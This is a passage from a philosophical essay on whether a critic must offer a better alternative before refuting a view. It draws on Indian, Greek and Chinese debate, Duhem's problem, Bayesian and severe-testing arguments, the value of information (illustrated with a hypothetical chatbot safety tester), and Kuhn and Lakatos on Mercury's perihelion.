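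In the twelfth century, Śrīharṣa defended refutation at much greater length in his *Khaṇḍanakhaṇḍakhādya*, roughly "The Sweets of Refutation". Nyāya philosophers said that nobody could take part in a debate without accepting that there are sources of knowledge. Śrīharṣa replied that debaters only have to agree on the rules. Two people can check whether an argument contradicts itself without settling what knowledge is. The Nyāya philosophers also argued with Buddhists and materialists who rejected their list of sources, so they evidently thought such people could debate.

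He then attacked their definitions one by one. One defined knowledge as awareness of something as it really is. But suppose someone guesses that a man has five shells in his closed fist and happens to be right. Someone else mistakes mist for smoke and infers that there is a fire, and by chance there is one. Both are aware of something true, but neither knows it. Edmund Gettier made counterexamples of this sort famous in 1963. Śrīharṣa offered no better definition because he thought every definition would fail.

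Śrīharṣa did have a view of his own. As a follower of Advaita Vedānta, he held that only a single consciousness is ultimately real, and that it reveals itself and needs no proof. He may have wanted to clear away the rival theories to make room for this view. The man with the mist is just as good a counterexample whatever his motive. Later Nyāya philosophers took his criticisms seriously. In the fourteenth century, Gaṅgeśa answered his doubts about cause and effect by pointing to what people do. Someone who lights a fire whenever he wants smoke can't also doubt that fire produces smoke.

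### How a sceptic gets to the bath

The Stoics had used a similar argument against the sceptics who ran Plato's Academy from the third century BCE. Arcesilaus, the first of them, argued against whatever thesis anyone put to him, but his main target was the Stoic theory of knowledge. Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, held that some sense impressions guarantee their own truth, because they come from a real thing and represent it exactly. In Cicero's account, Arcesilaus asked what would happen if a false impression could be exactly like a true one. Zeno then added that the impression must be of a kind that could not come from anything else. Arcesilaus accepted this condition but argued that no impression meets it, since people can't tell one twin or one egg from another.

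The Stoics also believed that a wise person never holds a mere opinion. So if no impression guarantees its own truth, a wise person should assent to nothing. Arcesilaus could draw this conclusion from Stoic premises without accepting any of them. During the argument, he had also got Zeno to improve his definition.

The Stoic Antipater posed a version of Vātsyāyana's dilemma. He argued that anyone who says nothing can be known should at least admit to knowing that. The Academic sceptic Carneades answered that "nothing" allows no exceptions, so he didn't claim to know this either. His answer is consistent, but it means he can only put his view forward as plausible.

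The objection about action was harder to meet. According to the Stoics, a person acts after assenting to an impression. A hungry man sees bread, assents to the thought that he should eat it, and reaches out. A man who assents to nothing would never reach out and would starve. Plutarch reports a more comical version, in which critics ask why a sceptic who wants a bath goes to the bathhouse instead of a mountain.

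Carneades answered that people can act on impressions they find persuasive without accepting them as true. Cicero gives the example of a wise man who boards a ship for a short voyage in calm weather, with a good crew and helmsman, without knowing that he will arrive. Carneades also distinguished degrees of persuasiveness. Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic, illustrates them with a man who sees a coil in a dark room and jumps over it, thinking it is a snake. He looks back and sees that it isn't moving, which suggests a rope. But snakes also lie still when they are numb with cold, so he prods it with a stick. When it still doesn't move, he treats it as a rope. A man with no time to check would have to go by his first impression.

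A Stoic could reply that to treat the coil as a rope is to believe that it is one. Carneades' pupil Clitomachus distinguished accepting something as true from merely going along with it. The difference is real in some cases, since a traveller at an unmarked fork may take the left road without believing that it leads to his destination. The difference is harder to see when a man has prodded the rope and then picks it up with his bare hands.

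Even if the Stoics were right about this, they would have shown only that nobody can live without beliefs, not that any impression guarantees its own truth, which is what Arcesilaus had denied. The objection also applies only to someone who suspends judgement about nearly everything. A critic who refutes one argument about sound still has other beliefs to act on.

### The rule in the *Mozi*

Unlike the Academics, the Mohists, followers of the Chinese thinker Mozi, held that anyone who criticises a view should offer a replacement. In the chapter on universal love that contains this rule, as many editors correct the text, Mozi compares criticism without a replacement to fighting a flood with water or a fire with fire.

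He is discussing the great harms of the world there, not knowledge. He has just traced these harms, such as strong states attacking weak ones, to people who care only for their own side. Following his own rule, he proposes to replace this partial care with inclusive care, which means caring about other people's families and states as one does about one's own.

Mozi defends this replacement by asking his critics to imagine a man who is putting on armour for battle, or leaving on a distant mission from which he may not return. He has to leave his parents, wife and children with one of two friends. The first believes in inclusive care and looks after his friends when they are hungry or ill. The second believes in partial care and does nothing for them. Mozi says that even people who condemn inclusive care would choose the first.

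The rule makes sense here because the man can't leave the question open. If he rejects one guardian, his children will have another or none, and having none also has consequences. In the grammarians' terms, rejecting a policy is always an implicative negation, because something else will happen in its place. But a philosopher who rejects a proof that sound is eternal can say he doesn't know whether it is, since his answer won't change anything about sound.

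Even for policies, the rule asks too much if it requires every critic to invent a new one. Someone who shows that a war will make everybody worse off can recommend not starting it. The rule also doesn't protect an argument from criticism if it compares too few options. Mozi's two friends are extreme cases, and a man who put his own children first but also fed other people's would probably make a good guardian. This criticism shows that the story of the guardians doesn't prove that inclusive care is right, but it leaves open whether it is.

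### The argument and the person who makes it

Critics of pure refuters accuse them of refuting themselves, of idleness and of bad faith. Of these, only self-refutation is a fault in an argument, and only when the conclusion undermines the premises, as it does when someone tries to prove that no argument proves anything. The later Mohists noticed that people who complain about critics can make the same mistake. One of their canons says that rejecting all criticism is perverse, since anyone who does so is criticising. But someone can point out that knowledge is intangible and doesn't last without undermining their own point, even if they are willing to say little else.

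An argument that undermines itself may still expose a problem in an opponent's view if the opponent holds all its premises. Sextus compared the sceptic who uses such an argument to a man who climbs a ladder and then kicks it over. The sceptic's opponents can't object that the premises are false while they hold them, but they can respond by revising one.

Calling a critic idle is a criticism of the person rather than the argument. Śrīharṣa may have owed his readers a definition of knowledge, but his example of mist that looks like smoke still refuted the definition he attacked. The charge bears on the argument only when the critic concludes that people should do something. For example, whether the soldier should avoid leaving his children with a certain friend depends on who else could take them.

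Bad faith is also a charge against the arguer, and it has some merit. Keating reports that the fourteenth-century philosopher Veṅkaṭanātha refused to recognise a dispassionate critic with no position of his own. Veṅkaṭanātha thought that anyone who really cared about the truth would want to reach a conviction, not just criticise. Keating suggests that a wrangler who hides his commitment to the opposite view is already failing to cooperate, so he may be more likely to use fallacies. This is a fair reason to listen carefully for quibbles. But Veṅkaṭanātha seems to me to expect too much, because a person may care about the truth and still have found only that one argument fails. Nor does an objection need bad faith to be bad, since the remark about the nine blankets would be a bad one even if a sincere pupil made it by mistake.

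## What a disproof is worth in logic and probability

In logic, a critic can disprove a theory without having a replacement for it. If a theory implies that something will happen and it doesn't, the theory is false. Logicians call this argument *modus tollens*. A critic can know that both premises are true without any idea what is true instead of the theory.

Hardly any real predictions follow from one theory alone, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century. To predict the result of an experiment, a physicist also has to assume that the instruments work, that nothing is disturbing them, and that various other theories are true. Philosophers call these extra premises *auxiliary assumptions*. If T and the auxiliaries A together imply O, and O turns out to be false, then T is false, A is false, or both are. This is *Duhem's problem*, and Laches had a version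 of it when he learnt that his three beliefs about courage conflicted.

Duhem's own example concerns light, which some physicists thought was a stream of particles and others thought was a wave. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds, and physicists took his result to show that light is faster in air. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem replied that the result counted only against the particle theory together with Newton's and Laplace's other assumptions, such as those about how water acts on the particles. He thought physicists could have kept the particle theory and changed another assumption instead. Even the claim about speeds depends on auxiliary assumptions, because Foucault saw a greenish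 spot of light to the right of a whitish one, according to the *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, and had to infer the speeds from that.

Astronomers have guessed both rightly and wrongly about which assumption to drop. When Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its calculated orbit, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan does not exist, and nobody could explain the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity. In the meantime astronomers went on using Newton's theory, which Kuhn and Lakatos would have thought normal. Still, anyone who said something was wrong with the calculation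 for Mercury was right, decades before anyone had a better one.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further than Duhem and claimed that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who can't find the brick houses she expected on Elm Street could keep her belief that they are there by deciding that she is on the wrong street or hallucinating. Larry Laudan objected that this shows only that people can keep a belief, not that it would be reasonable to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds his objection too quick, because Quine also thought that people can revise their standards of good reasoning. A critic doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the people she has to persuade already share most of her standards. They will want to know why they should blame T instead of A.

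### Blaming one assumption

A critic's simplest contribution is evidence for A. After the failed prediction, T can be true only if A is false, so a person who is still 99% sure of A can give T a probability of at most 1%. The chatbot firm, for instance, can check that the tester's transcripts are genuine without knowing why its chatbot failed or how to repair it. The critic therefore needs well-supported auxiliaries rather than a replacement for T.

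Blame is harder to assign when the auxiliary assumptions are doubtful. The philosopher Jon Dorling worked through such a case in 1979, and Mayo (1996) sets out and criticises his analysis in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*. Astronomers had used Newton's theory (T) to calculate how quickly the moon's motion was speeding up. They assumed that friction from the tides was too weak to matter (A), and their answer disagreed with observation. Dorling imagines an astronomer who beforehand gives T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and who thinks the two are independent. The observation is impossible if both are true, and the astronomer thinks it is fifty times as probable if A is false as if only T is false.

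Bayes' rule tells him how to revise these probabilities. For each possibility he multiplies its earlier probability, or *prior*, by the probability it gives to the observation. He then divides by the total, so that the new probabilities, or *posteriors*, add up to 1. Only the ratios matter, so 1 can stand for the smaller probability of the observation and 50 for the larger:

- T true, A false: 0.9 × 0.4 × 50 = 18
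- T false, A true: 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06
- Both false: 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 2

The total is 20.06. The probability of T is now 18 ÷ 20.06, or 0.897, so it has hardly changed, while the probability of A has dropped from 0.6 to 0.003. The astronomer should therefore attribute the discrepancy to the tides.

Mayo objects that anyone can run this calculation backwards. An astronomer who was sure about the tides but only mildly confident in Newton's theory could swap the numbers and conclude that Newton was wrong. Following the rule keeps each astronomer consistent but doesn't show whose starting probabilities are right. Mayo also thinks Dorling's figure of 0.003 is too strong a conclusion. If the astronomers had only weak evidence about tidal friction, they had no good reason to blame either Newton's theory or the tides. They should have said they didn't know yet and investigated the tides.

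Scientists quite often judge a criticism without first agreeing on which theory is right. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars during a solar eclipse to see whether the sun bends light as Einstein had predicted. One set of results disagreed with Einstein, and Arthur Eddington blamed distortion in a mirror. Eddington believed in Einstein's theory, which made supporters of Newton more suspicious of him, but Mayo says that nobody treated his belief as evidence. The argument depended on a technical analysis of the data, which Eddington used to show that the mirror was at fault. Astronomers could follow that analysis whichever theory of gravity they preferred.

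### Severe tests

Mayo calls a check that can support or refute an assumption a *severe test*. According to her definition, restated in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), a hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and, with high probability, would have agreed less well if it were false. A chatbot that answers ten questions about vitamins without mentioning a child's dose has passed a test, but not a severe one, because a chatbot that routinely gives such doses could easily have passed too.

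A critic who says that H is false is also making a claim, so she has to meet the same standard. She needs a result that would have been very improbable if H were true, but she doesn't need to say in which of the many possible ways H is false.

Suppose the chatbot firm claims that no more than one conversation in ten thousand contains a child's dose, and a tester finds three in a random sample of ordinary conversations. If she sampled fifty and the true rate was one in ten thousand, the chance of finding three or more would be about two in a hundred million, so the firm's claim is almost certainly false. If she sampled thirty thousand, the chance at the same rate would be over half, so her result gives little reason to doubt the claim. A tester who chooses her messages to provoke a failure can't use these probabilities, because her conversations aren't a random sample, but she can still refute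 a claim that no conversation ever contains a child's dose.

Statisticians disagree about whether the way a tester searched matters once she has her results. Suppose she had kept sampling until she found a third dose. Mayo thinks this affects how good the tester's evidence is, because it affects how often such a search would mislead her. Supporters of *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable two hypotheses make the data, say it makes no difference if the data are the same. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* argues that Mayo's own measure, severity, doesn't converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for a severe pass changes with the sample's size.

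Mayo's second complaint about Bayes factors concerns people who do offer an alternative. A white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black. Seeing one is also infinitely more probable if 90% of swans are white than if all are black, so anyone who compares only these two hypotheses has overwhelming evidence for 90%. But we can hardly tell from one white swan whether the proportion is 90%, 30% or 5%. Mayo calls this mistake the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. Someone who won't listen to a critic until she names a rival hypothesis may make the same mistake, by accepting her rival just because his own hypothesis has failed.

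### Room for theories nobody has thought of

Duhem had seen this danger in Foucault's experiment. Even if the experiment had refuted the particle theory, he said, light might be something other than a wave. One way to allow for this is to include a *catch-all hypothesis*, which says that none of the theories so far stated is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed it in 1970 as a way of keeping an open mind. With a theory T, one rival R and a catch-all C, Bayes' rule for evidence E becomes:

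P(T | E) = P(T) P(E | T) ÷ [P(T) P(E | T) + P(R) P(E | R) + P(C) P(E | C)]

Here P(T) is the prior probability of T, and P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence E if T is true, called the *likelihood* of T.

*The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon, 1990) discusses a case that fits this formula. Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the moon. This is impossible in Ptolemy's system, which puts the earth at the centre, and certain in Copernicus's, which puts the sun there. A hypothetical astronomer gives Ptolemy's system a probability of 0.90, and Copernicus's system and the catch-all 0.05 each. He trusts the telescope and assumes for now that the phases are equally likely on Copernicus's system and on the catch-all.

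| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copernicus | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Catch-all | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

In one sense the astronomer now knows less than he did. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, by multiplying each probability p by the base-2 logarithm of 1/p and adding up the results. The toss of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. The astronomer's uncertainty rose from 0.57 bits, when he was nearly sure of Ptolemy, to 1.00 bit now that he is torn between two possibilities. A colleague who wanted him to be confident might complain that Galileo had only confused him.

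But he was confident of something false. Another measure, relative entropy, shows how far the evidence has moved him. It takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of each new probability to the old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities. Both surviving hypotheses have become ten times as probable, so the astronomer has gained 3.32 bits relative to his prior. Whichever of them is true, he now gives it a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.05.

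He also had good reason to look, even if all he wanted was to be less uncertain. Before he looked, he thought there was a 90% chance that the phases would be missing, which on these assumptions would have made him certain of Ptolemy, and a 10% chance that they would appear and leave him with one bit of uncertainty. He could therefore expect to have 0.1 bits left, down from 0.57. A person who learns by Bayes' rule can never expect a test to make him more uncertain on average, though a particular result may.

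The weak point in this calculation is the likelihood of the catch-all. Salmon calls the question of its value "utterly intractable", because the catch-all contains every theory that nobody has yet conceived, and we would have to foresee the future of science to say how well those theories would predict the phases of Venus. The statistician G. A. Barnard had made a similar point to the Bayesian L. J. Savage in a discussion published in 1962 and excerpted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). He said that probabilities have to add up to one over all the possibilities, and that we can never list all the hypotheses that might explain some data.

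For a strict disproof, the unknown likelihood, y, hardly matters. Ptolemy's posterior is zero whatever y is, because his likelihood is zero. The value of y affects only how the probability is divided between the survivors. Copernicus ends up with 1 ÷ (1 + y), which is 0.5 if y is 1 and approaches 1 as y approaches zero. The astronomer's final uncertainty therefore lies between zero and one bit, and he gains at least 3.32 bits.

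It matters a lot when the evidence is only improbable on the theory. Suppose the astronomer thinks there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the telescope would produce the phases even if Ptolemy were right, and has never heard of Copernicus, so that the catch-all has a prior of 0.10. If y is 1, Ptolemy's probability falls from 90% to about 8%. If y is also 1%, it stays at 90%, because the phases are equally surprising whether or not Ptolemy is right. It is then fair to ask the critic whether anything else would make the result less surprising. Copernicus's theory would help her answer, but she could also test the telescope on distant ships and show that it doesn't produce false crescents, which would reduce the 1%.

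Salmon's own solution is to compare theories with each other instead of asking how probable each one is. When the astronomer divides the posterior of one theory by that of another, the denominators in Bayes' rule cancel, which removes the catch-all. This leaves the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods. But Mayo points out that when both theories imply the evidence, only the priors matter, so the astronomer will prefer whichever theory he preferred before. The comparison can also make the winning theory look better than it is. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed that the sun goes round the earth and the other planets go round the sun. His system also implies the phases of Venus, so Galileo had refuted Ptolemy without showing that Copernicus was right.

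*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) keeps the catch-all but gives it no definite numbers. Its prior and likelihood stay in the equations as unknowns, and the ratios between the stated hypotheses can be calculated as usual. When somebody thinks of a new theory, she "shaves off" part of the catch-all's probability for it, which leaves the ratios between the old theories unchanged. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on inductive logic, a doctor may allow that some unknown disease is causing a patient's symptoms. When researchers discover a new disease, she can move it out of the catch-all and consider it by name.

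Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate their method with a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about three in ten thousand for a careless one, so the result favors a careless kitchen by more than three million to one. But the result is unlikely under either hypothesis, and the inspector wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. If they are, five positives are certain. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the probability that the strips are contaminated is over 99.9% after the five positives.

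Before anyone suspected the strips, the restaurant's owner could have objected that five infected dishes out of five would be extraordinary even in a filthy kitchen. It would have been a poor answer to say that the only other hypothesis being considered was three million times worse. His objection would have given the inspector a reason to look for another explanation. She had also assumed from the start that the strips worked, which is one of Duhem's auxiliary assumptions.

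### What a finding is worth to someone who has to decide

Comparisons are not always enough for someone who has to act. The philosopher John Earman asked how anyone could use Salmon's ratios in ordinary decision theory, which requires the probabilities themselves. To decide whether to release its product, for example, the chatbot firm needs to know how likely the chatbot is to be safe, not just that it is safer than a competitor's.

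Suppose releasing the chatbot is worth +10 to everyone concerned if it is safe and −100 if it isn't, and holding it back is worth 0. The firm estimates a 0.95 probability that the chatbot is safe. The expected value of releasing it is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so the firm should release it.

Now it hires a critic. If the chatbot has a flaw, she finds it with probability 0.8, and she never reports a flaw that isn't there. A critic who raised false alarms would be worth less. The probability that she finds a flaw is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, and the probability that the chatbot is unsafe but she misses the flaw is 0.01. The table shows how much each result contributes to the expected value of each choice.

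| | Release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| She finds a flaw | 0.04 × (−100) = −4 | 0 |
| She finds nothing | 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.5 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 0 |

Without the critic, the firm has to choose a whole column, and the better one has an expected value of 4.5. If she reports first, the firm can choose the better entry in each row, holding the chatbot back if she finds a flaw and releasing it otherwise. That raises the expected value to 8.5, a gain of 4, even though she hasn't fixed any flaw or suggested a fix.

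The mathematician I. J. Good published a general proof of this in 1967, and Skyrms explains it in *The Value of Knowledge*. A person who chooses the best entry in every row can never do worse than one who chooses a single column, because she could always pick that same column. So free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might change what the person does. Savage had already proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another version in an article that Hosiasson published in 1931. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, which covers a critic who can only say that a flaw is likely.

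Skyrms sets out the theorem's assumptions. Finding out must not spoil the thing in question, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The person must also expect to react sensibly to what she learns. A prisoner who knows that his captor is about to make him believe the opposite of every result would do better not to look. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which values an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. On that theory, someone might refuse a free look into a box because agreeing to look is a bad sign about what is in it.

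The figure of 0.8 is as hard to estimate as the likelihood of the catch-all, because it is meant to cover flaws that nobody has imagined. If the critic would find a flaw with probability d, her work is worth 5d, which is 4 when d is 0.8 and 1 when d is 0.2. The firm can't be sure how much to pay her, but her work has some value as long as d is above zero.

Her work can be worth nothing even though she is very good at it. If the firm had thought the chatbot only 50% likely to be safe, it would have held it back without asking her. Even if she then found nothing, the remaining risk would outweigh the benefit of releasing it, so the firm would hold it back whatever she reported. At 80%, the firm would also hold the chatbot back on its own, but a search that found nothing would now justify a release. Her work would again be worth 4, with all of that value coming from the times when she finds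 nothing to criticize.

### When it is fair to ask for something better

Suppose an engineer can repair any flaw the critic finds, at a cost of c. The firm would then get 10 − c from a repaired chatbot instead of 0 from one that it holds back. The critic finds a flaw with probability 0.04, so the engineer adds 0.04(10 − c) to the expected value, as long as c is less than 10. Even a free repair would add only 0.4, a tenth of what the critic added by finding the flaw, because most of the benefit comes from not harming people, and the firm can achieve that by holding the chatbot back.

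The firm may be unable to hold the chatbot back, perhaps because it has signed a contract or because a health service has already closed the telephone line that parents used to ring. Without a repair, the firm will then release the chatbot whatever the critic finds, so the expected value is 4.5 with or without her, and the finding alone is worth nothing. If the engineer can repair the flaw, the firm gets 10 − c instead of −100, and the finding is worth 0.04(110 − c). The table gives the totals when the repair cost, c, is 2.

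| | The firm can hold back | The firm must release |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Critic, no repair | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Critic and repair | 8.82 | 8.82 |

The final totals are the same, but the critic's report by itself is worth 4 when the firm can hold back and nothing when it can't. So it is sometimes reasonable to complain that a critic has nothing better to offer. A mechanic who finds a crack in a wing before take-off has helped even if nobody at the airport can mend it, because the passengers can stay on the ground. A pilot who learns of the crack in flight also needs to know what to do about it.

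Even then, the complaint is about whether the finding is useful, not whether it is true. If someone has to keep acting, it is fair to ask for something better, but there is no reason the critic should have to provide it.

The replacement does not have to be a repair, either. Zero was too high a value for holding the chatbot back if parents would then guess the dose. If holding it back is worth h, the critic's finding is worth 0.04(100 + h), provided h is low enough that the firm would have released the chatbot without the finding. If h is −100, going without the chatbot is as bad as using an unsafe one, and the finding is worth nothing. If somebody then reopens the telephone line and raises h to −20, the finding is worth 3.2, although the chatbot is no better than before.

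## What a rival proposal adds to a criticism

A finding can be true even when nobody can act on it. Some philosophers of science, though, have argued that a critic hasn't refuted a theory until somebody has a better one. If they are right, an astronomer who shows only that a theory gives the wrong orbit for a planet hasn't yet refuted it.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used the word *paradigm* for the theories, methods and model solutions that scientists in a field share, such as Newton's mechanics. He held that scientists give up a paradigm only when they accept another one, after comparing both with nature and with each other, and never just because it conflicts with what they observe.

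He supports this partly with history. In the eighteenth century, astronomers used Newton's theory to calculate how fast the moon's perigee, its closest point to the earth, moves. They got half the observed figure, and for sixty years nobody could say why. A few people proposed changing Newton's law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Clairaut showed that astronomers had made a mathematical mistake in applying the law. Newton's theory also gave the wrong speed for sound, and physicists later found the reason through experiments on heat done for another purpose. It would have been wrong to abandon Newton's theory over either discrepancy.

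Kuhn also argues that observations conflict with every theory somewhere, and that a scientist who stopped to examine each conflict would get little done. Scientists get their problems and methods from a paradigm, so in his view they can't do research without one. Dropping a paradigm without replacing it is therefore "to reject science itself", and he says a scientist who does this will look to his colleagues like the carpenter who blames his tools.

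Kuhn thinks that rejecting a paradigm without offering another reflects on the scientist and not on the paradigm, so a scientist who gives up the field may still be right about the paradigm's faults.

### Lakatos against Popper

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, built the need for a rival into his definition of falsification. According to Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, scientists have falsified a theory T only if somebody has proposed another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

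- T′ predicts new facts, which are improbable or even impossible according to T.
- T′ explains everything that T explained successfully.
- Scientists have confirmed some of the new predictions.

Lakatos argues that a theory is not falsified until there is a better one. He starts from Duhem's problem, that a physicist can always blame a failed prediction on some other assumption. If a critic has no alternative theory, Lakatos says, her apparent refutation shows "nothing but the poverty of our imagination" in thinking up an assumption that would rescue the theory.

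Lakatos's older colleague Karl Popper had put refutation before the search for a replacement. In the passages Lakatos quotes, Popper says that scientists reject a theory if experiments contradict it, and that the refutation compels them to look for a better one. Popper granted that they usually have another hypothesis ready by then. Lakatos answered that they must have one. In an earlier paper, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he contrasts Popper, who considers criticism central to science, with Kuhn, who thinks it has no place there except in a crisis.

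Some of this quarrel is about words. Lakatos suggests in a footnote that people might call Popper's refutations "anomalies" and say "superseded" where he himself says "falsified". "Superseded" compares two theories, so a theory can be superseded only by another theory. Whether the first theory is true does not depend on the second, and Lakatos adds that one theory can supersede another even when observations conflict with both.

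People still disagree about how much anyone can know about T's faults before T′ comes along. Lakatos says that scientists shouldn't treat any experimental result by itself as evidence against a theory, and that only hindsight lets them pick out the crucial results from among dozens of anomalies. The orbit of Mercury is a good test of this claim because it was one of his favourite examples and astronomers waited more than half a century for the better theory.

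### What astronomers knew about Mercury

Mercury orbits the sun in an ellipse that itself slowly turns, so the perihelion, the point nearest the sun, moves round too. Zeleny's *Mercury's Perihelion Precession* (2008) gives the observed rate as 574.1 arcseconds a century, an arcsecond being 1/3600 of a degree. Under Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for 531.6 of these. That leaves about 43 to explain, a rate so small that the perihelion would need about three million years to go once round the sun. According to Koberlein's *Span of a Heartbeat*, Mercury reaches its perihelion about half a second later on each orbit than Newton's theory implies.

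Leverrier announced the discrepancy to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 12 September 1859, according to MacTutor's *12th September*. His own figure, 38 arcseconds, was a little low (ThatsMaths' *Mercury’s Mercurial Orbit* (2022) retells the calculation). He blamed a supposed planet, Vulcan, or else a belt of asteroids. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, his colleagues didn't doubt his work and were delighted with it, because something unexplained might lead to a discovery, as it had with Neptune. So they looked for Vulcan. Leverrier was still convinced that it existed when he died in 1877, though others were losing faith by then.

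Simon Newcomb and Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity rather than add a planet. In their version, the force falls off with distance to the power 2.0000001612 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ, a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians on each revolution. Their δ gives 0.104 arcseconds per revolution, and Mercury makes 415 revolutions in a century, which accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds. But the same angle applies to every orbit. The moon goes round the earth more than 1,300 times a century, so its orbit would turn by about 140 extra arcseconds, which astronomers can rule out by observation. Big Think adds that the change would also make the predicted orbits of Venus and the earth wrong.

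By 1900, astronomers knew that Newton's law, their list of bodies in the solar system and their other assumptions could not all be right. They knew the size and direction of the error. They had looked for the obvious missing planet and not found it, and they could show that one way of changing the law made its predictions worse elsewhere. None of this required a better theory. But they couldn't tell whether to blame the law or some unseen matter near the sun.

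An astronomer who said in 1900 that Newton's law of gravity was false would have been right, but partly by luck. An astronomer who said that the accepted Newtonian account of the solar system was wrong somewhere would have known that this was true. Lakatos's remark about poverty of imagination is fair only to the first astronomer.

Einstein could say where the fault lay. From general relativity he derived the angle by which an orbit turns on each revolution:

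6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For Mercury the formula gives 42.98 arcseconds a century. Koberlein puts the modern measured excess at 42.45, with an uncertainty of 0.65, so the two agree. Leverrier had chosen the mass of his planet to fit the discrepancy, and Newcomb and Hall had chosen their power the same way. Einstein had nothing to choose, because astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons. His explanation therefore settled which assumption was false, which the earlier ones hadn't done.

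Astronomers might have made some progress without Einstein by ruling out any unseen matter that could pull Mercury off course, but they didn't have the instruments for that. When the other assumptions are as doubtful as they were in this case, a successful rival theory may be the quickest, and sometimes the only practical, way to find out which assumption to drop.

The criticism also helped in finding the replacement. Einstein had wanted to explain Mercury's motion since 1907, according to the University of Seville's *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury*, and he made it a requirement for his theory. Earlier versions of the theory gave 18 arcseconds, far too little. The derivation that worked appeared on 18 November 1915, shortly before he reached his final equations (MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion*). Kuhn says that Mercury played no part in creating the crisis that led to relativity,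 and he may be right, since hardly anyone had doubted Newton because of it. But it gave Einstein a way to test drafts of his theory. Leverrier had supplied an alternative with his criticism, as people ask critics to do, and Einstein could use the criticism even though the alternative was wrong.

### Accepting a theory and working on it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two attitudes that scientists can take to a theory. They can accept it, which roughly means treating it as true, or pursue it, which means spending their time developing it. Each calls for different reasons. *Rationally warranted promise*, a paper on how to judge what is worth pursuing, gives Laudan's test for pursuit as the rate at which an idea solves scientific problems. A young theory with little evidence may do well on that test, and so may an old one that scientists know to be slightly wrong. Lichtenstein (2021),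 in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, points out that philosophers disagree about what it means to "choose" a theory, since some think that accepting one involves believing it and others don't.

The thesis that a theory falls only to a better one means something different for each of these attitudes. If it means that nobody should stop accepting a theory as true until a better one exists, the case of Mercury is a counterexample. An astronomer in 1900 could reasonably have stopped believing that the Newtonian account was exactly right. She would have had no other account to believe, but people often have no settled belief on a question.

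The thesis is much more plausible if it means that nobody should stop working with a theory until there is another to work with. Astronomers could use Newton's theory to predict eclipses and the return of comets, though they were half a second out on Mercury. They could not have calculated an eclipse from the hypothesis that some other theory was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that Lakatos thought the astronomers were right to stay with Newton, and this seems correct as a claim about which theory they should have worked with.

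Even so, a scientist who has lost faith in a theory can work on the failure itself instead of looking for a successor. Kuhn describes scientists in a crisis who know they can't be quite right and try to isolate the trouble and make it more striking. They may also leave the problem to a later generation with better tools, which is one of three ways Kuhn says a crisis can end. Kuhn quotes a letter that Wolfgang Pauli wrote a few months before Werner Heisenberg published his new quantum mechanics. Pauli found physics so confused that he wished he had been a film comedian and had never heard of it. He had no alternative to offer, but he evidently knew that something was badly wrong.

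Lakatos himself supplied a way to criticise without a rival. In his later terms, scientists working on a *research programme* protect a hard core of central claims, such as Newton's laws, by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it whenever a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating otherwise. Assuming an eighth planet led astronomers to Neptune, while assuming Vulcan led to failed searches. A critic can tell the two cases apart by what astronomers found, without proposing a rival.

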